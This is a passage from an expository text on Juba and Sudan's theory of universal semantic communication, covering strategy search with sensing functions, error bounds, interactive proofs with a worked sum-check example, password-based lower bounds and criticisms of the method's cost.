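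1. A program can list the user's possible strategies as *U*₁, *U*₂, *U*₃ and so on, and can supply a sensing function and a grace period of *B*ᵢ rounds for each.
2. Every server in the class is guarded helpful: at least one strategy on the list has a sensing function that is strongly viable with that server and weakly safe with the whole class.

If both conditions hold, there is a universal user for the class.

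Each server needs only one strategy with a viable test, but the tests for the wrong strategies must be safe too. Every strategy can be given a safe test, because a test that always reports failure is safe. With that test, however, the user drops the strategy even if it works.

The universal user proceeds as follows:

1. Start with *i* = 1.
2. Run *U*ᵢ for *B*ᵢ rounds and ignore its sensing function.
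3. Keep running *U*ᵢ for as long as its sensing function outputs 1.
4. At the first 0, add 1 to *i* and go back to step 2.

The user never declares the search finished. Even if it has used the right strategy for years, it keeps checking and would still switch if a 0 appeared.

Juba compares this arrangement to a control system, in which the sensing function supplies the feedback and a separate controller chooses the strategy. Nothing in the controller is specific to printing or file formats, so it works for any goal. It could also use a cleverer search than going down a list, as long as it has the same feedback.

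### Why the search succeeds

The proof is simplest when viability is perfect, meaning the right strategy's test is certain to output 1 in every round after the grace period. It has two steps.

*The user never abandons a good strategy.* Suppose *U*ᵢ has a test that is strongly viable with the actual server. Strong viability holds from every starting state, so earlier attempts do no harm. The test always outputs 1 after *B*ᵢ rounds, and the user ignores its outputs before then.

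*The user always abandons a failing strategy.* Suppose the user stayed with *U*ⱼ forever and the execution failed. By weak safety, the test would output 0 infinitely many times. The grace period is finite, so at least one of those zeros would come after it, and the user would have switched strategies.

The user therefore never gets past *U*ᵢ. It switches finitely many times and then stays with one strategy, which must work. The wrong strategies before it ran for finitely many rounds, so they caused only finitely many failures, which a compact goal allows. The final strategy may come before *U*ᵢ on the list, because a strategy designed for another printer may happen to work with this one.

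The theorem does not help if a single spoiled page permanently ruins the goal. Every continuation after that page fails, so a safe test must keep reporting failure, but a viable test must stop reporting it. No test can do both, so no server meets the second condition.

### When the test raises false alarms

Strong viability requires only a 2/3 chance that the test gives no bad verdict after the grace period. The user may therefore abandon the right strategy with probability up to 1/3, and the algorithm above would never return to it. The user can't solve this by going through the whole list and starting again, because the list may be infinite.

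Goldreich and colleagues have the user revisit strategies in the order

1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4, …

in which every strategy appears infinitely often. Each visit to the right strategy gives at least a 2/3 chance of staying for good, whatever state the earlier attempts left behind. The chance of leaving it 20 times is below one in three billion, and the chance of leaving it for ever is zero.

The revisits delay the search, so the sixth strategy in this order first comes up on the 21st trial. The user may also run strategies from further down the list before settling on one, including some that need much more computation.

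### Counting the errors

The theorem so far guarantees only that the number of failures is finite, because weak safety sets no limit on how late the first 0 may come. With strong safety, Goldreich and colleagues obtain a definite bound. They count an error for every round in which the running verdict *R*′ is 0 and for every round that begins an undecided stretch longer than *B*. If the tests are perfect and *U*ᵢ is the right strategy, the number of errors is at most

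2*B*ᵢ + 4(*B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *B*ᵢ₋₁).

The first term covers errors under the right strategy, which may cause *B*ᵢ errors during its grace period and up to *B*ᵢ more afterwards, since this version of strong safety doesn't require an alarm for a run with so few errors. A wrong strategy *U*ⱼ may cause *B*ⱼ errors during its grace period. The first error after that leads to a 0 within 2*B*ⱼ rounds, each of which may bring another error. The total for *U*ⱼ is therefore at most 3*B*ⱼ, which is within the 4*B*ⱼ allowed by the stated bound.

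Suppose a printer accepts the sixth format on the user's list, and every grace period is 3 rounds. The right format accounts for at most 2 × 3 = 6 errors and the five wrong ones for at most 4 × 5 × 3 = 60, so the bound is 66 errors. If the right format were the hundredth on the list, the bound would be 1,194.

A single slow test can dominate the total even if it belongs to a wrong strategy. If the third format had a grace period of 1,000 rounds instead of 3, the bound for the sixth would rise from 66 to 4,054.

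Prompt detection matters because delays raise the bound on errors. If the referee's verdicts reach the user 2^20 rounds late, a test that copies them needs a grace period of at least that length, and the bound for the sixth format is then more than 23 million errors. The original theorem doesn't distinguish this user from the one with at most 66 errors, because both bounds are finite.

For tests that may give up to *B* false alarms at any time, counting bad verdicts can lead to more errors than waiting out a grace period, because the user switches only after more than *B* bad verdicts, and up to *B* errors can occur for each one. The error bound becomes 2*B*ᵢ² plus three times the sum of the squares of the earlier *B*s, which is 153 in the example of the six formats.

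With imperfect tests, the bound applies to the expected number of errors. A test that sometimes misses a failure raises the factor from 4 to only 6. False alarms are a bigger problem because they send the user further down the list, where grace periods may be longer. If each visit ends in a false alarm with probability *ε*, the theorem requires every grace period to be less than 1/(2*ε*) times the one before, which is 1.5 times for *ε* = 1/3. If the grace periods grew much faster, the rare long searches could make the expected number of errors infinite.

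### Choosing the order of trial

The bound depends on the right strategy's position in the list, and the user can choose the order. Goldreich and colleagues recommend ordering the strategies from most to least likely to work, given the user's prior beliefs about the server. A user whose first guess is right loses nothing by being prepared to search, and a user whose first guess is wrong still succeeds after a limited number of errors.

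For example, suppose that 90% of printers use one of the six formats and 2% use each of the other five, with all grace periods still 3 rounds. The bound averages 9.6 errors over all printers if the user tries the common format first and 62.4 if the user tries it last. The worst case is 66 errors in either order, and the user succeeds with every printer even if the assumed percentages are wrong.

### Searching when only one result counts

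With a one-shot goal, the user has to hold back any final answer until the test accepts, and then stop.

The user also needs protection against strategies that never finish. In an endless goal, a strong test counts a stall as a failure, but a one-shot test may give no verdict until there is a result. The user can't wait for *U*₁ to finish before trying *U*₂, and it doesn't know how long the right strategy will take.

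Juba and Sudan solved this in their first paper by running the strategies under growing time limits. In phase *i* the user runs the first *i* strategies, and the *j*-th of them gets 2^(*i*−*j*) steps:

| Phase | *U*₁ | *U*₂ | *U*₃ | *U*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | | |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Every strategy eventually gets as much time as it needs. Suppose the sixth strategy is the right one and takes 1,000 steps. It first gets enough time in phase 16, when its limit is 1,024 steps. By the end of that run the user has spent about 130,000 steps, not counting the tests.

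The method comes from Leonid Levin, who published it in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Levin's search runs all possible programs, gives each a share of the time, and checks their outputs. Apart from the time spent checking, it takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program that solves the problem. Juba and Sudan adapted the search by letting the programs exchange messages with a server and using the sensing function as the check.

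The constant can be enormous. In the schedule above, moving the right strategy one place down the list doubles the time. Juba and Sudan mention an alternative that gives the *j*-th strategy *i* − *j* + 1 steps in phase *i*, so each strategy's limit grows by one step per phase. This is much slower for the sixth strategy, taking about 170 million steps. But for a strategy in the millionth place that takes 1,000 steps, the total number of steps has 18 digits under the alternative and more than 300,000 digits under the doubling schedule.

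A long search also needs a more reliable test, because every failed attempt is another chance for a false acceptance. If a test wrongly accepts one failure in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, a user who makes 1,000 failed attempts has about a 63% chance of stopping on one of them. Juba and Sudan therefore repeat each check many times and accept only if a majority of the repetitions pass. They also run a slow, direct solution of Bob's problem alongside the search. This limits the number of attempts and ensures that Bob eventually finishes even if Alice is no help.

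### Staying within polynomial time

If the strategies on the list run in polynomial time, the universal user can too. This is surprising, because a program that can imitate every polynomial-time program does not normally run in polynomial time itself. If its running time is limited to some fixed power of *n*, some of the programs it has to imitate take longer than that.

The universal user avoids this problem because Goldreich and colleagues measure its running time separately for each server. With a given server and perfect viability, it never goes beyond some fixed strategy *U*ᵢ in its list. Its running time is then no greater than that of the slowest of the first *i* strategies, provided the list can be produced quickly. For instance, if these strategies take *n*², *n*⁵ and *n*³ steps, the user takes about *n*⁵. With another server, the right strategy may be further down the list, and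 the exponent may be higher.

Juba and Sudan proved that no fixed power of the input length gives Bob enough time to work with every helpful server, unless he could solve every problem in PSPACE without help. Their proof uses an Alice who answers a question only if Bob adds very long padding to it. If a fixed power limits his time, Bob can ask her only about inputs much shorter than his own. He could answer those questions himself by applying the same method to them, so he would not need her.

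The number of wrong strategies doesn't affect whether the user runs in polynomial time, because it doesn't grow with the size of the task. That number can still be exponential in the length of the right program, and for some classes of servers no user can avoid this.

### What the user has learned

At the end of a successful search, the user has a strategy that works with this server for this goal. Goldreich and colleagues take a strategy that already works with a familiar server and add a translator, an invertible function that rewrites each outgoing message. Its inverse rewrites each reply. If the combination achieves the goal with the new server, they call the function a good translator for that strategy, server and goal. It may still mistranslate messages that the strategy never sends, so a user that has learned how to print may not know how to ask how much ink is left.

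Sudan asks in the 2009 slides whether the user has learned the server's language, and answers "Formally No!" but "Functionally Yes!", because the user could hardly solve such hard problems otherwise. This reasoning depends on the problems being too hard for the user alone. Juba and Sudan acknowledge in their first paper that if the user could have solved them alone, he may be fooling himself in taking his success as a sign that he can communicate with the server.

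In their second report, Juba and Sudan suggest that a language is a way to communicate efficiently over the long term, so they do not conclude that common languages are unnecessary. They were not sure whether a language mainly saves bits or rounds of conversation.

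## Delegating a computation the user cannot do

The search for a strategy needs a safe test, but a laptop with a hard question can't build one by computing the answer itself. In their founding 2008 theorem, Juba and Sudan give such a test for the hardest questions in PSPACE and show that no user can extend the method to questions outside PSPACE.

### The theorem and its converse

The user is a randomised polynomial-time program with a yes-or-no question, and the server may have unlimited computing power. For this goal, Juba and Sudan call a server helpful if at least one such program gets the right answer from it with probability at least 2/3 on every input, whatever messages the server has exchanged before.

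The condition about earlier messages excludes servers whose knowledge is inaccessible. For example, a server might hold an infinite random sequence of secret bits and reverse its *i*-th answer whenever the *i*-th bit is 1. A user that happened to contain the first few bits could get a few right answers, but no program can contain the whole sequence.

The theorem states that for every PSPACE-complete problem, a single randomised polynomial-time user gets the right answer from every helpful server. If the server is unhelpful or malicious, the user may need more than polynomial time, but its probability of giving a wrong answer is still at most 1/3. Juba and Sudan consider this protection against wrong answers sensible even for a user that trusts the server.

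The converse concerns problems outside PSPACE and applies to any class of helpful servers that is closed under translation. This means that if the class contains a server, it also contains every server that behaves the same way in another language, however that second server reacts to messages outside its language. Every user fails with at least one server in such a class.

A user who fully understood and trusted an all-powerful server could learn the answer to any question, including those no program can answer. Complexity theorists already knew that a user who understands the server but does not trust it can get reliable answers only to problems in PSPACE. Juba and Sudan found the same limit for a user who trusts the server but does not understand it. They mention virus detection as a task that may well lie beyond this limit.

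### Testing a claim by conversation

The user's test is an *interactive proof*. For thousands of years, a proof was a list of formulas that followed from axioms by fixed rules (Kalai 2025, *Lecture 20*). In the mid-1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff replaced the list with a conversation between a weak *verifier* and a powerful *prover*. AI researchers have since adapted this arrangement for debates between models.

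An interactive proof must satisfy *completeness*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and *soundness*, meaning that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. In lecture slides from Georgetown University, soundness must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the problems that have interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. His proof relies mainly on a protocol called *sum-check*, which one can carry out by hand in a small case.

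### A sum-check by hand

Take the polynomial

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + 2*x*₁*x*₂ + 3

and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The prover claims to know the sum of *g* over the four inputs in which each variable is 0 or 1. The four values are 3, 3, 4 and 6, so the true sum is 16.

The verifier could add four numbers itself, but suppose it can evaluate *g* only once. It asks the prover to sum *g* over *x*₂ alone and leave *x*₁ as an unknown *x*. An honest prover computes *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) = (*x* + 3) + (3*x* + 3) and sends 4*x* + 6. The verifier checks that the values of this expression at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. It then picks a random number, replaces *x*₁ with it, and repeats the procedure for *x*₂. The table shows an honest run and a run in which the prover claims a total of 17. In both, the verifier's random numbers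 are 37 and 20.

| Step | True claim: 16 | False claim: 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's expression for *x*₁ | 4*x* + 6 | 5*x* + 6 |
| Values at 0 and 1, added | 6 + 10 = 16 | 6 + 11 = 17 |
| Value at 37 | 53 | 90 |
| Prover's expression for *x*₂ | 74*x* + 40 | 10*x* + 40 |
| Values at 0 and 1, added | 40 + 13 = 53 | 40 + 50 = 90 |
| Value at 20 | 5 | 38 |
| Verifier's own value of *g*(37, 20) | 5: accept | 5: reject |

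The dishonest prover has to send a false expression, because the values of the true one, 4*x* + 6, add up to 16 and the verifier would immediately reject the claim of 17. Two different expressions of the form *ax* + *b* agree for at most one of the 101 possible values of *x*. In the table, 5*x* + 6 and 4*x* + 6 agree only at 0. If the verifier had picked 0, the false claim would have become true, and the prover could have been honest from then on. Any other number leaves the prover with a new false claim, here that the remaining sum is 90 instead of 53, so it has to lie again.

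For each of the two variables, the prover can get a false claim past the check by luck with probability at most 1/101. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. If it runs the protocol three times with fresh random numbers and accepts only if every run succeeds, the probability falls below one in 100,000.

The verifier must pick each number after receiving the prover's expression. A prover that knew in advance that the first number would be 37 could send 87*x* + 66. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 17, as the false claim requires, and its value at 37 is 53, the true value. The prover could then answer the second round honestly, and the verifier would accept 17.

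Delegating saves the verifier work when there are many variables. With 100 variables, the sum has 2^100 terms, a number with 31 digits, but the verifier still checks only one short expression per variable and evaluates the polynomial once. Kalai gives the general bound on the chance of accepting a false claim as *dm*/*p*, where *m* is the number of variables, *d* is the highest power of any one variable, and *p* is the modulus. For 100 variables, *d* = 1 and a modulus of 101, the bound is 100/101, which is too high to be useful, so the verifier needs a larger prime. Any prime above a billion brings the bound below one in ten million.

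Logical questions can be turned into sums of this kind by writing "true" as 1, "false" as 0, "*a* and *b*" as *ab*, and "not *a*" as 1 − *a*. The number of ways to make a formula true is then the sum of its polynomial over all 0/1 inputs. Extending the method to all of PSPACE requires further steps to keep the powers in the polynomials low.

### Making the server act as prover

The helpful server might only answer questions about one PSPACE-complete problem, such as who wins a given Hex position, in a language the user doesn't know. Juba and Sudan turn it into a prover in two steps, even if it wasn't designed to prove anything.

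The user first breaks the prover's messages into single bits. In the honest run above, the prover's first message was 4*x* + 6. With seven bits for each coefficient, the user can obtain this message by asking 14 yes-or-no questions, such as "is the third bit of the first coefficient a 1?" A program with polynomial memory can compute what an honest prover would send, so each question belongs to PSPACE. The user can therefore translate each question into a Hex position in polynomial time.

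The user then passes the position to the strategy it is trying. The strategy exchanges messages with the server in the language it assumes the server uses, and returns a yes or a no. The user combines these answers, one bit each, into the prover's message and checks it as the verifier would.

Suppose the server writes 0 for yes and 1 for no, but the user's current strategy interprets them the opposite way. Every bit is reversed, so the user gets 123*x* + 121, which is 22*x* + 20 modulo 101, instead of 4*x* + 6. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 62, not 16, so the proof fails and the user tries another strategy.

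The user does not need to know why a proof failed. Whether the strategy mistranslates, the server malfunctions or the server lies, the verifier receives wrong messages. Soundness covers every possible sequence of wrong messages, so the test is safe with every server. It is also viable with every helpful server, because the right strategy gives the user an honest prover. That strategy may still get a third of its answers wrong, so Juba and Sudan have the user ask each question several times and take the majority answer.

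With each strategy, the user attempts two proofs, one that the answer to its original question is yes and one that the answer is no. Both kinds of proof exist for problems in PSPACE, because a program that decides whether a player can force a win also decides whether the player cannot.

### Why no user can get more than PSPACE

Juba and Sudan prove the converse. If a user succeeds with every helpful server, and no server can fool it with probability above 1/3, then a program with a polynomial amount of memory can solve the same problem without any server.

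The program simulates a server that chooses its messages only to end the conversation as early as possible. With a real helpful server, the user needs some polynomial number *p* of steps on average, so the chance that it needs more than 6*p* steps is below 1/6. The simulated server ends conversations at least as quickly, so the user stops within 6*p* steps with probability above 5/6. The user's answer is wrong with probability at most 1/3, so the user answers correctly within 6*p* steps with probability above 5/6 − 1/3 = 1/2. The program can compute the chance of a "yes" by playing out the possible conversations one after another, as it would the continuations of a Hex position. It answers "yes" if that chance exceeds 1/2.

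Juba and Sudan show that if a user succeeds with every helpful server, no unhelpful server can fool it. Suppose an unhelpful server does fool the user on some input, and the user's longest message in that conversation has 50 bits. They build a new server that answers messages of up to 50 bits as the unhelpful server does. If a message starts with 51 zeros, the new server removes them and answers the rest as a helpful server would. It counts as helpful because a user can get all the right answers from it by starting every message with 51 zeros. But the original user never sends a message that long on that input, so the new server fools it too, and the user does not succeed with every helpful server.

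The construction yields a wrong answer on one input, and Sudan warns in the 2009 slides that the argument leads to only finitely many mistakes. These mistakes are enough to rule out a universal user, but they don't show that a user would do badly on most of the questions that matter for its goal.

### Servers that can answer but not prove

A server that can solve a PSPACE-complete problem can also play the prover, because the prover's task is itself in PSPACE. This may fail for an easier problem, because a helpful server might be able to solve only that problem, while the honest prover in every known proof needs more computational power. The user could then get correct answers without being able to recognise them.

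Mihir Bellare and Goldwasser had already studied proofs without this gap, which they called *competitive*. In a competitive interactive proof, the honest prover is a randomised polynomial-time program whose only help is answers to the problem itself. A problem has a universal user for all its helpful servers if and only if both the problem and its complement (the same problem with yes and no exchanged) have competitive interactive proofs. Juba and Sudan report this result, which Goldreich and colleagues observed and Juba's thesis proves in detail.

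If such proofs exist, the user can apply the construction for PSPACE unchanged. Conversely, if a universal user exists, it can serve as the verifier. The prover passes messages between this user and a source of right answers, and the verifier accepts if the user concludes "yes". The proof is sound because, by the trick with the zeros, no server can make a universal user give wrong answers.

Goldreich and colleagues name *graph isomorphism* as a problem that has competitive proofs. Two networks of points and lines are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. To test a claim that networks *A* and *B* are not isomorphic, the user secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the server whether the result is isomorphic to *A*. If the claim is true, a server that can decide isomorphism always answers correctly, and its answer identifies the network the user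 picked. If the claim is false, the shuffled network gives no information about the pick, so any server's answer matches the pick only half the time. The chance that its answers match all of 20 such picks is below one in a million.

Goldreich and colleagues think it unlikely that every problem has such a proof, even among those in *NP*, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. A server that only answers yes or no may give the user no efficient way to find the short proof.

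### Servers without memory

A server with no memory can't adapt its replies to hide an earlier mistake, so the user can test it with a program checker instead of an interactive proof. The checker takes an input and a program that supposedly solves the problem. If the program is correct, the checker must return the right answer. If the program has a fault, the checker must either return the right answer or report the fault. It must meet both requirements with high probability.

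Every problem with a universal user also has a program checker, but Juba and Sudan explain why the reverse is unlikely. Checkers exist for the hardest problems in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. This class contains PSPACE, and theorists expect it to be larger. If it is, a user can get reliable answers to some questions from a memoryless server but not from helpful servers in general. The limit on helpful servers in general does not apply to memoryless ones because its proof uses an imaginary server that adapts its messages to the conversation.

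Real servers usually have memory, but the user may be able to erase it. Goldreich and colleagues call a server *resettable* if a certain message returns it to its initial state. A power switch would be a physical equivalent of this message. They prove that if a problem has a program checker, one polynomial-time user can solve it with every server in a class of helpful, resettable ones. All the servers must respond to the same reset message, because the user has to know that message before learning anything else about their language. The theorem also assumes that the user can list the servers and compute, for each, a limit on the expected number of errors made by a user that already speaks its language.

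The user resets the server before each question from the checker and then starts a new conversation. Each answer now depends only on the question and on any coin tosses, as if the server had no memory.

Even a helpful server may get its first few tasks wrong, and a reset returns it to that unreliable start. The user therefore repeats the same question many times after each reset and takes the majority answer. The user also slowly increases the number of resets over the endless series of questions, so that the chance of a wrong result for the *i*-th question is at most 1/(*i* + 1)². The expected total number of wrong results is then less than one.

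The guarantee covers only servers that actually return to their initial state. If a server acknowledged the reset message but kept a record of earlier questions, it could again adapt its answers to them, and the checker might accept a wrong answer.

### Answers that are their own proof

For some problems, the user can check the server's answer without a conversation. If the user needs to factor 1,022,117 and the server replies with 1,009 and 1,013, the user can multiply the two numbers to confirm the reply. This works whether or not the server has a memory or is honest. The check uses no random numbers, so it can't accept a wrong factorisation by bad luck. Sudan lists breaking cryptosystems among the extensions of the theorem, and many cryptosystems depend on problems of this sort.

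Even a server that only answers yes or no can help with factoring. The user can ask whether the number has a factor between 2 and 500, then keep halving the range. If 1,022,117 has any factors other than 1 and itself, the smallest is at most 1,011, so ten questions are enough to find it.

For many yes-or-no questions, only a "yes" is easy to check. A server can prove that there is a route under 1,000 kilometres through 50 cities by giving the user one, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The server may have missed a short route, or the user may have misunderstood the reply.

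In their first paper, Juba and Sudan also treat this case, for a server that is no more powerful than the user but has picked up some useful knowledge. They count the server as helpful if, with suitable translators for questions and replies, it produces a checkable proof for at least a polynomial fraction of randomly drawn questions, such as one in *n*². A single failure doesn't show that a pair of translators is wrong, so the user measures each pair's success rate over many questions and moves to the next pair if the rate is too low. It has to remember only its place in the list of pairs and a few counts. Juba and Sudan prove that after polynomially many questions, this user has found proofs for at least a polynomial fraction of them, though the fraction may be much smaller than a user who knew the language would achieve.

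### The objection that nobody has such a server

In the 2009 slides, Sudan summed up the complaint about the server's power as "Who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server?"

Proving can also be much harder than computing. According to Kalai, the prover in Shamir's protocol needs at least *T*^*S* steps to prove the result of a computation that takes *T* steps and *S* bits of memory. A server could run a computation of a million steps and 1,000 bits in well under a second, but proving the result this way would take at least 10^6000 steps, which is infeasible.

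Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum removed much of this burden in 2008 with a protocol whose prover needs only polynomially more time than the computation itself. They treat the computation as a circuit, a network of gates arranged in layers, each of which combines two values from the layer below. If the final output is wrong, at least one of the two values that went into it must be wrong. A verifier that asked for both values and followed one at random at each layer, down to the input it already knows, might catch a false claim only about once in a million attempts with 20 layers. Sum-check lets the verifier test a whole layer at once, so an error is unlikely to go undetected. The verifier's work then depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers, so the saving is greatest for computations that a circuit can do in few layers.

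In their second report, Juba and Sudan used this protocol to scale the theorem down to ordinary machines. They imagine a handheld device that must solve a large planning problem with the help of any server within wireless range. The device can read its input, but its working memory is only proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For a million-bit input, it can store only a few 20-bit numbers. Juba and Sudan proved that, for any of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, one such user can get correct answers from every server that helps some user with equally little memory. The server needs only the power of a normal computer.

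The general theory also covers servers weaker than the user. In one example from the second report, the user searches for an object by inspecting one location at a time, and would recognise it on sight. A server that merely remembers where the object is can save the user a long search, and the user can test the server's directions by looking where they lead.

This reply shows that the theory applies to far more than all-powerful servers, but a user who needs the answer to a PSPACE-complete question still has to find a server that can compute it.

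Even in mathematics, a server's knowledge can make up for a lack of computing power. Juba and Sudan consider a user that wants to learn a theorem it could not have proved alone, from a server that may know only a small collection of theorems. The user can easily check the server's proof, but it must also make sure that the theorem is worth learning. It therefore searches for a proof itself and accepts the theorem only if that search fails.

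## What the search costs

The universal user runs in polynomial time with each helpful server, but the wrong strategies it tries first can multiply its work by a factor exponential in the length of the right program. Juba and Sudan give a bound for the more gradual of their two schedules, in which each strategy gets one more step per phase. If the shortest program that works with the server has *b* bits and takes *n*^*k* steps, the search takes at most a constant times 2^(4*b*) · *n*^(4*k*) · *p*(*n*) steps, where *p* is a polynomial that depends on the problem. For a 100-bit program, the factor 2^(4*b*) has 121 digits. If a third party who knew both machines gave the user the program, the number of steps would grow only polynomially with the program's length.

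A sensible protocol may not have a short description in the user's programming language. By a classical result, the choice of language changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant number of bits, but Juba and Sudan argue that this constant is the problem. If the server's designer can describe the protocol in 10 bits but describing it in the user's language takes 40, the extra 30 bits make the search about a billion times longer.

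### Servers with a password

A cleverer search cannot avoid this cost in general. Goldreich and colleagues prove this with *password-protected* servers. Any helpful server can be given a password *x*, a string of *L* bits. If a message starts with *x*, the protected server responds to the rest of the message as the original server would. Otherwise, it sends only empty messages and its state does not change.

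The protected server is still helpful. A user strategy that works with the original server also works with the protected one if it puts *x* in front of every message. The world receives the same messages, so the number of errors is the same. The class of user strategies must contain the modified strategy, but adding a fixed prefix takes so little time that any natural class will contain it.

The server checks the password in every round because a strategy must succeed from any starting state. A user that started in the middle of a conversation would not know whether it had already given the password.

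Real protocols contain such passwords, although their designers don't think of them that way. A file sent to a PostScript printer, for example, is supposed to begin with "%!PS-Adobe". Juba calls these openings "magic strings". For a user that has never encountered PostScript, this one is a ten-character (80-bit) password.

### Why some password must be expensive

The lower bound applies to goals that need a server's help. Goldreich and colleagues call a goal *nontrivial* if, for every user strategy in the class, some world strategy keeps the running verdict from ever becoming 1 while the server stays silent. Printing is nontrivial because a silent printer never produces a correct page.

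Suppose for now that with a silent server the verdict is 0 in every round. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Run the user with a silent server for *m* rounds. It makes *m* errors and sends the server at most *m* messages.
2. Replace the silent server with a protected one, and draw its password at random from the 2^*L* possibilities. Until a message begins with the password, the user sees exactly what it saw before and behaves in the same way.
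3. Each message begins with only one string of *L* bits, so *m* messages try at most *m* passwords. The chance that the right one is among them is at most *m*/2^*L*.
4. Let *m* be 2^(*L*−1). With probability at least 1/2, the user makes all *m* errors, so the expected number of errors is at least 2^(*L*−2).

This is an average over all passwords, so at least one password must cause the user to make that many errors. For *L* = 20, the user has at least an even chance of making 524,288 errors, so the lower bound on the average is 262,144.

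If we ignore delays in the server's replies, a user that tried one password per round would make about a million errors in the worst case. This is only four times the lower bound, so no method can do much better. A password drawn at random has at least a 90% chance of causing the user to make more than 100,000 errors, so the difficulty isn't limited to a few passwords.

Goldreich and colleagues' theorem gives a general bound of only 2^((*L*−3)/2), or about 362 errors for *L* = 20. This bound is lower because the verdict may also be ⊥, meaning undecided. They use a single number *b* both as the limit on errors and as the length beyond which an undecided stretch counts as an error. Suppose the verdict is 0 once every 724 rounds and undecided in between. Over 524,288 rounds this gives about 724 errors, and no undecided stretch is long enough to add to them. If the zeros were much rarer, the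 stretches between them would be long enough to count. The number of errors in *m* rounds is therefore at least about the square root of *m*. Because the user again has at least an even chance of making them all, the bound is half of 724, or 362.

| Password length in bits | Bound if the verdict is always 0 or 1 | Bound if it may be undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 262,144 | about 362 |
| 40 | about 275 billion | about 371,000 |
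| 80 | about 3 × 10^23 | about 389 billion |

In both cases the user has at least an even chance of spending 524,288 rounds without finding a 20-bit password, so the smaller bound does not mean a faster search. The cases differ only in how many of those rounds count as errors. Goldreich and colleagues also show that the general bound cannot be raised much, by describing a referee whose negative verdicts become rarer as a silent run goes on. This referee gives only about 1,500 negative verdicts in the first million rounds.

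A program that contains the password is about *L* bits longer than one for the unprotected server. The number of errors therefore grows exponentially with the length of the right program, as in the upper bound for the universal user.

### The cost of getting a hard question answered

For a computational question, the argument needs an extra assumption, because a user that could answer the question alone would not need the password. Juba and Sudan prove that if a universal user for a PSPACE-complete problem ran in time polynomial in the input length *n* and less than exponential in the password's length, randomised polynomial-time programs could solve every problem in PSPACE without any server.

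Suppose the input has 1,000 bits, the password has 40, and the user takes at most a million steps. There are about 1.1 trillion passwords, and the user can try at most a million of them. So for at least one password, the user's chance of getting any reply from the server is below one in a million. The server with that password is helpful, so the user must answer correctly with probability at least 2/3. Since the user almost never gets a reply, a program can simulate it with a silent server and be right almost as often. Repeating the simulation and taking the majority answer makes the result reliable. The password only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length *n*, so the user's assumed running time remains polynomial.

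Juba and Sudan conclude that restricting the theory to servers that work with fast, simple users is not enough. Adding a password to a message takes almost no time, so the restricted class would still include password-protected servers.

A server that answers every question can also make the search long. In their first draft, Juba and Sudan describe one that encrypts its answers, so it helps only a user with the right private key. If a user could quickly find a way to read the answers, the same method would break the encryption. This argument gives a weaker bound. If the encryption is secure, the search time grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the key, but it might be far from exponential.

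### The charge that "try and check" is obvious and useless

In his 2009 slides, Sudan listed "enumerating interpreters is too slow" among the principal criticisms of the work. Others thought the method too obvious to need a theory. Goldreich and colleagues accept that trying things and checking the results is straightforward, and even present their theorem as confirming a common human practice. They argue that their contribution was to isolate the idea of sensing. Once a user has a test, going through a list is one way to use it, and there may be better ways in some cases.

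Some readers also thought the theory restated inductive inference, the study of how a learner finds a rule by working through hypotheses, or Hutter's work on universal agents. Goldreich and colleagues answer that the solutions are similar but address different problems, because Hutter's agent acts directly on its environment and there is no server with which it could have a misunderstanding.

The objection that the theory is obvious seems fair for the search but not for the rest. Someone can know how to go through a list without knowing whether a safe test exists. Interactive proofs provided such a test for PSPACE, and a separate argument showed that no user can go beyond PSPACE.

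The method's developers largely concede that it is impractical. Goldreich and colleagues advise against implementing it and call their feasibility result only a first step. In his thesis abstract, Juba calls the overhead without any common background "too severe for such practical purposes". Three years later he wrote that nobody should be "particularly happy" with strategies that perform so poorly, and that it was still premature to expect acceptable performance.

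Juba and Sudan's strongest defense of their slow algorithm is the lower bound, which shows that every alternative is about as slow. But the lower bound depends on the class of servers, which they chose, so the complaint still applies to that choice. The class includes locked servers because the definition of helpfulness requires only that somebody can use the server. Juba and Sudan later made much the same point. If the owner set a password to keep strangers out, a slow search is what the owner wanted, and no one would expect a communication protocol to break in quickly. But the slowness is a real failure if the password is a header that the designer thought any intelligent user would guess. The original definition does not distinguish between these two servers, a defect that Juba and Sudan addressed with their model of compatible beliefs.

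Some of the difficulty would remain even without passwords. Juba and Vempala proved a similar bound for servers that report whether each message was right. If any of a million messages could be the right one in a given round, the user will make at least half a million errors with some server in the class.

Goldreich and colleagues conjectured that for some natural classes of servers, the overhead would be proportional to the logarithm of the server's position in the list instead of to the position itself. For the millionth server, the overhead would then be a factor of about 20 instead of a million. The criticism still applies if the class of servers isn't restricted in some such way.

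How much the search time matters in practice depends on how much the user has to guess. Sudan wrote in 2012 that trying every interpretation was still the only known option in general, but pointed out that a considerate local would give a tourist directions such as "Straight, straight, straight, then right". If the tourist knows that three unfamiliar words mean "straight", "left" and "right" in some order, he has only six translations to try. With ten words and ten meanings, he would have more than 3.6 million.

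Juba uses the same idea for a device whose network has changed its packet format. The device searches for a short patch that converts packets from the old format to the new one, rather than for a complete new program. There are only about two million patches of up to 20 bits, however long the complete program is, and few passwords are short enough to fit in one.

The advice to designers to give users a way to sense progress still holds despite the criticism, but following it does not make the search fast. Sudan acknowledges in his slides that the approach distinguishes right from wrong without solving the search problem. Even with a perfect test that reports every failure immediately, a user facing a 20-bit password will typically need hundreds of thousands of attempts, because each failure rules out only one password. A designer who wants strangers to connect quickly therefore also needs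 to limit how much they have to guess.

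## Reducing the cost with shared expectations, learning and richer feedback

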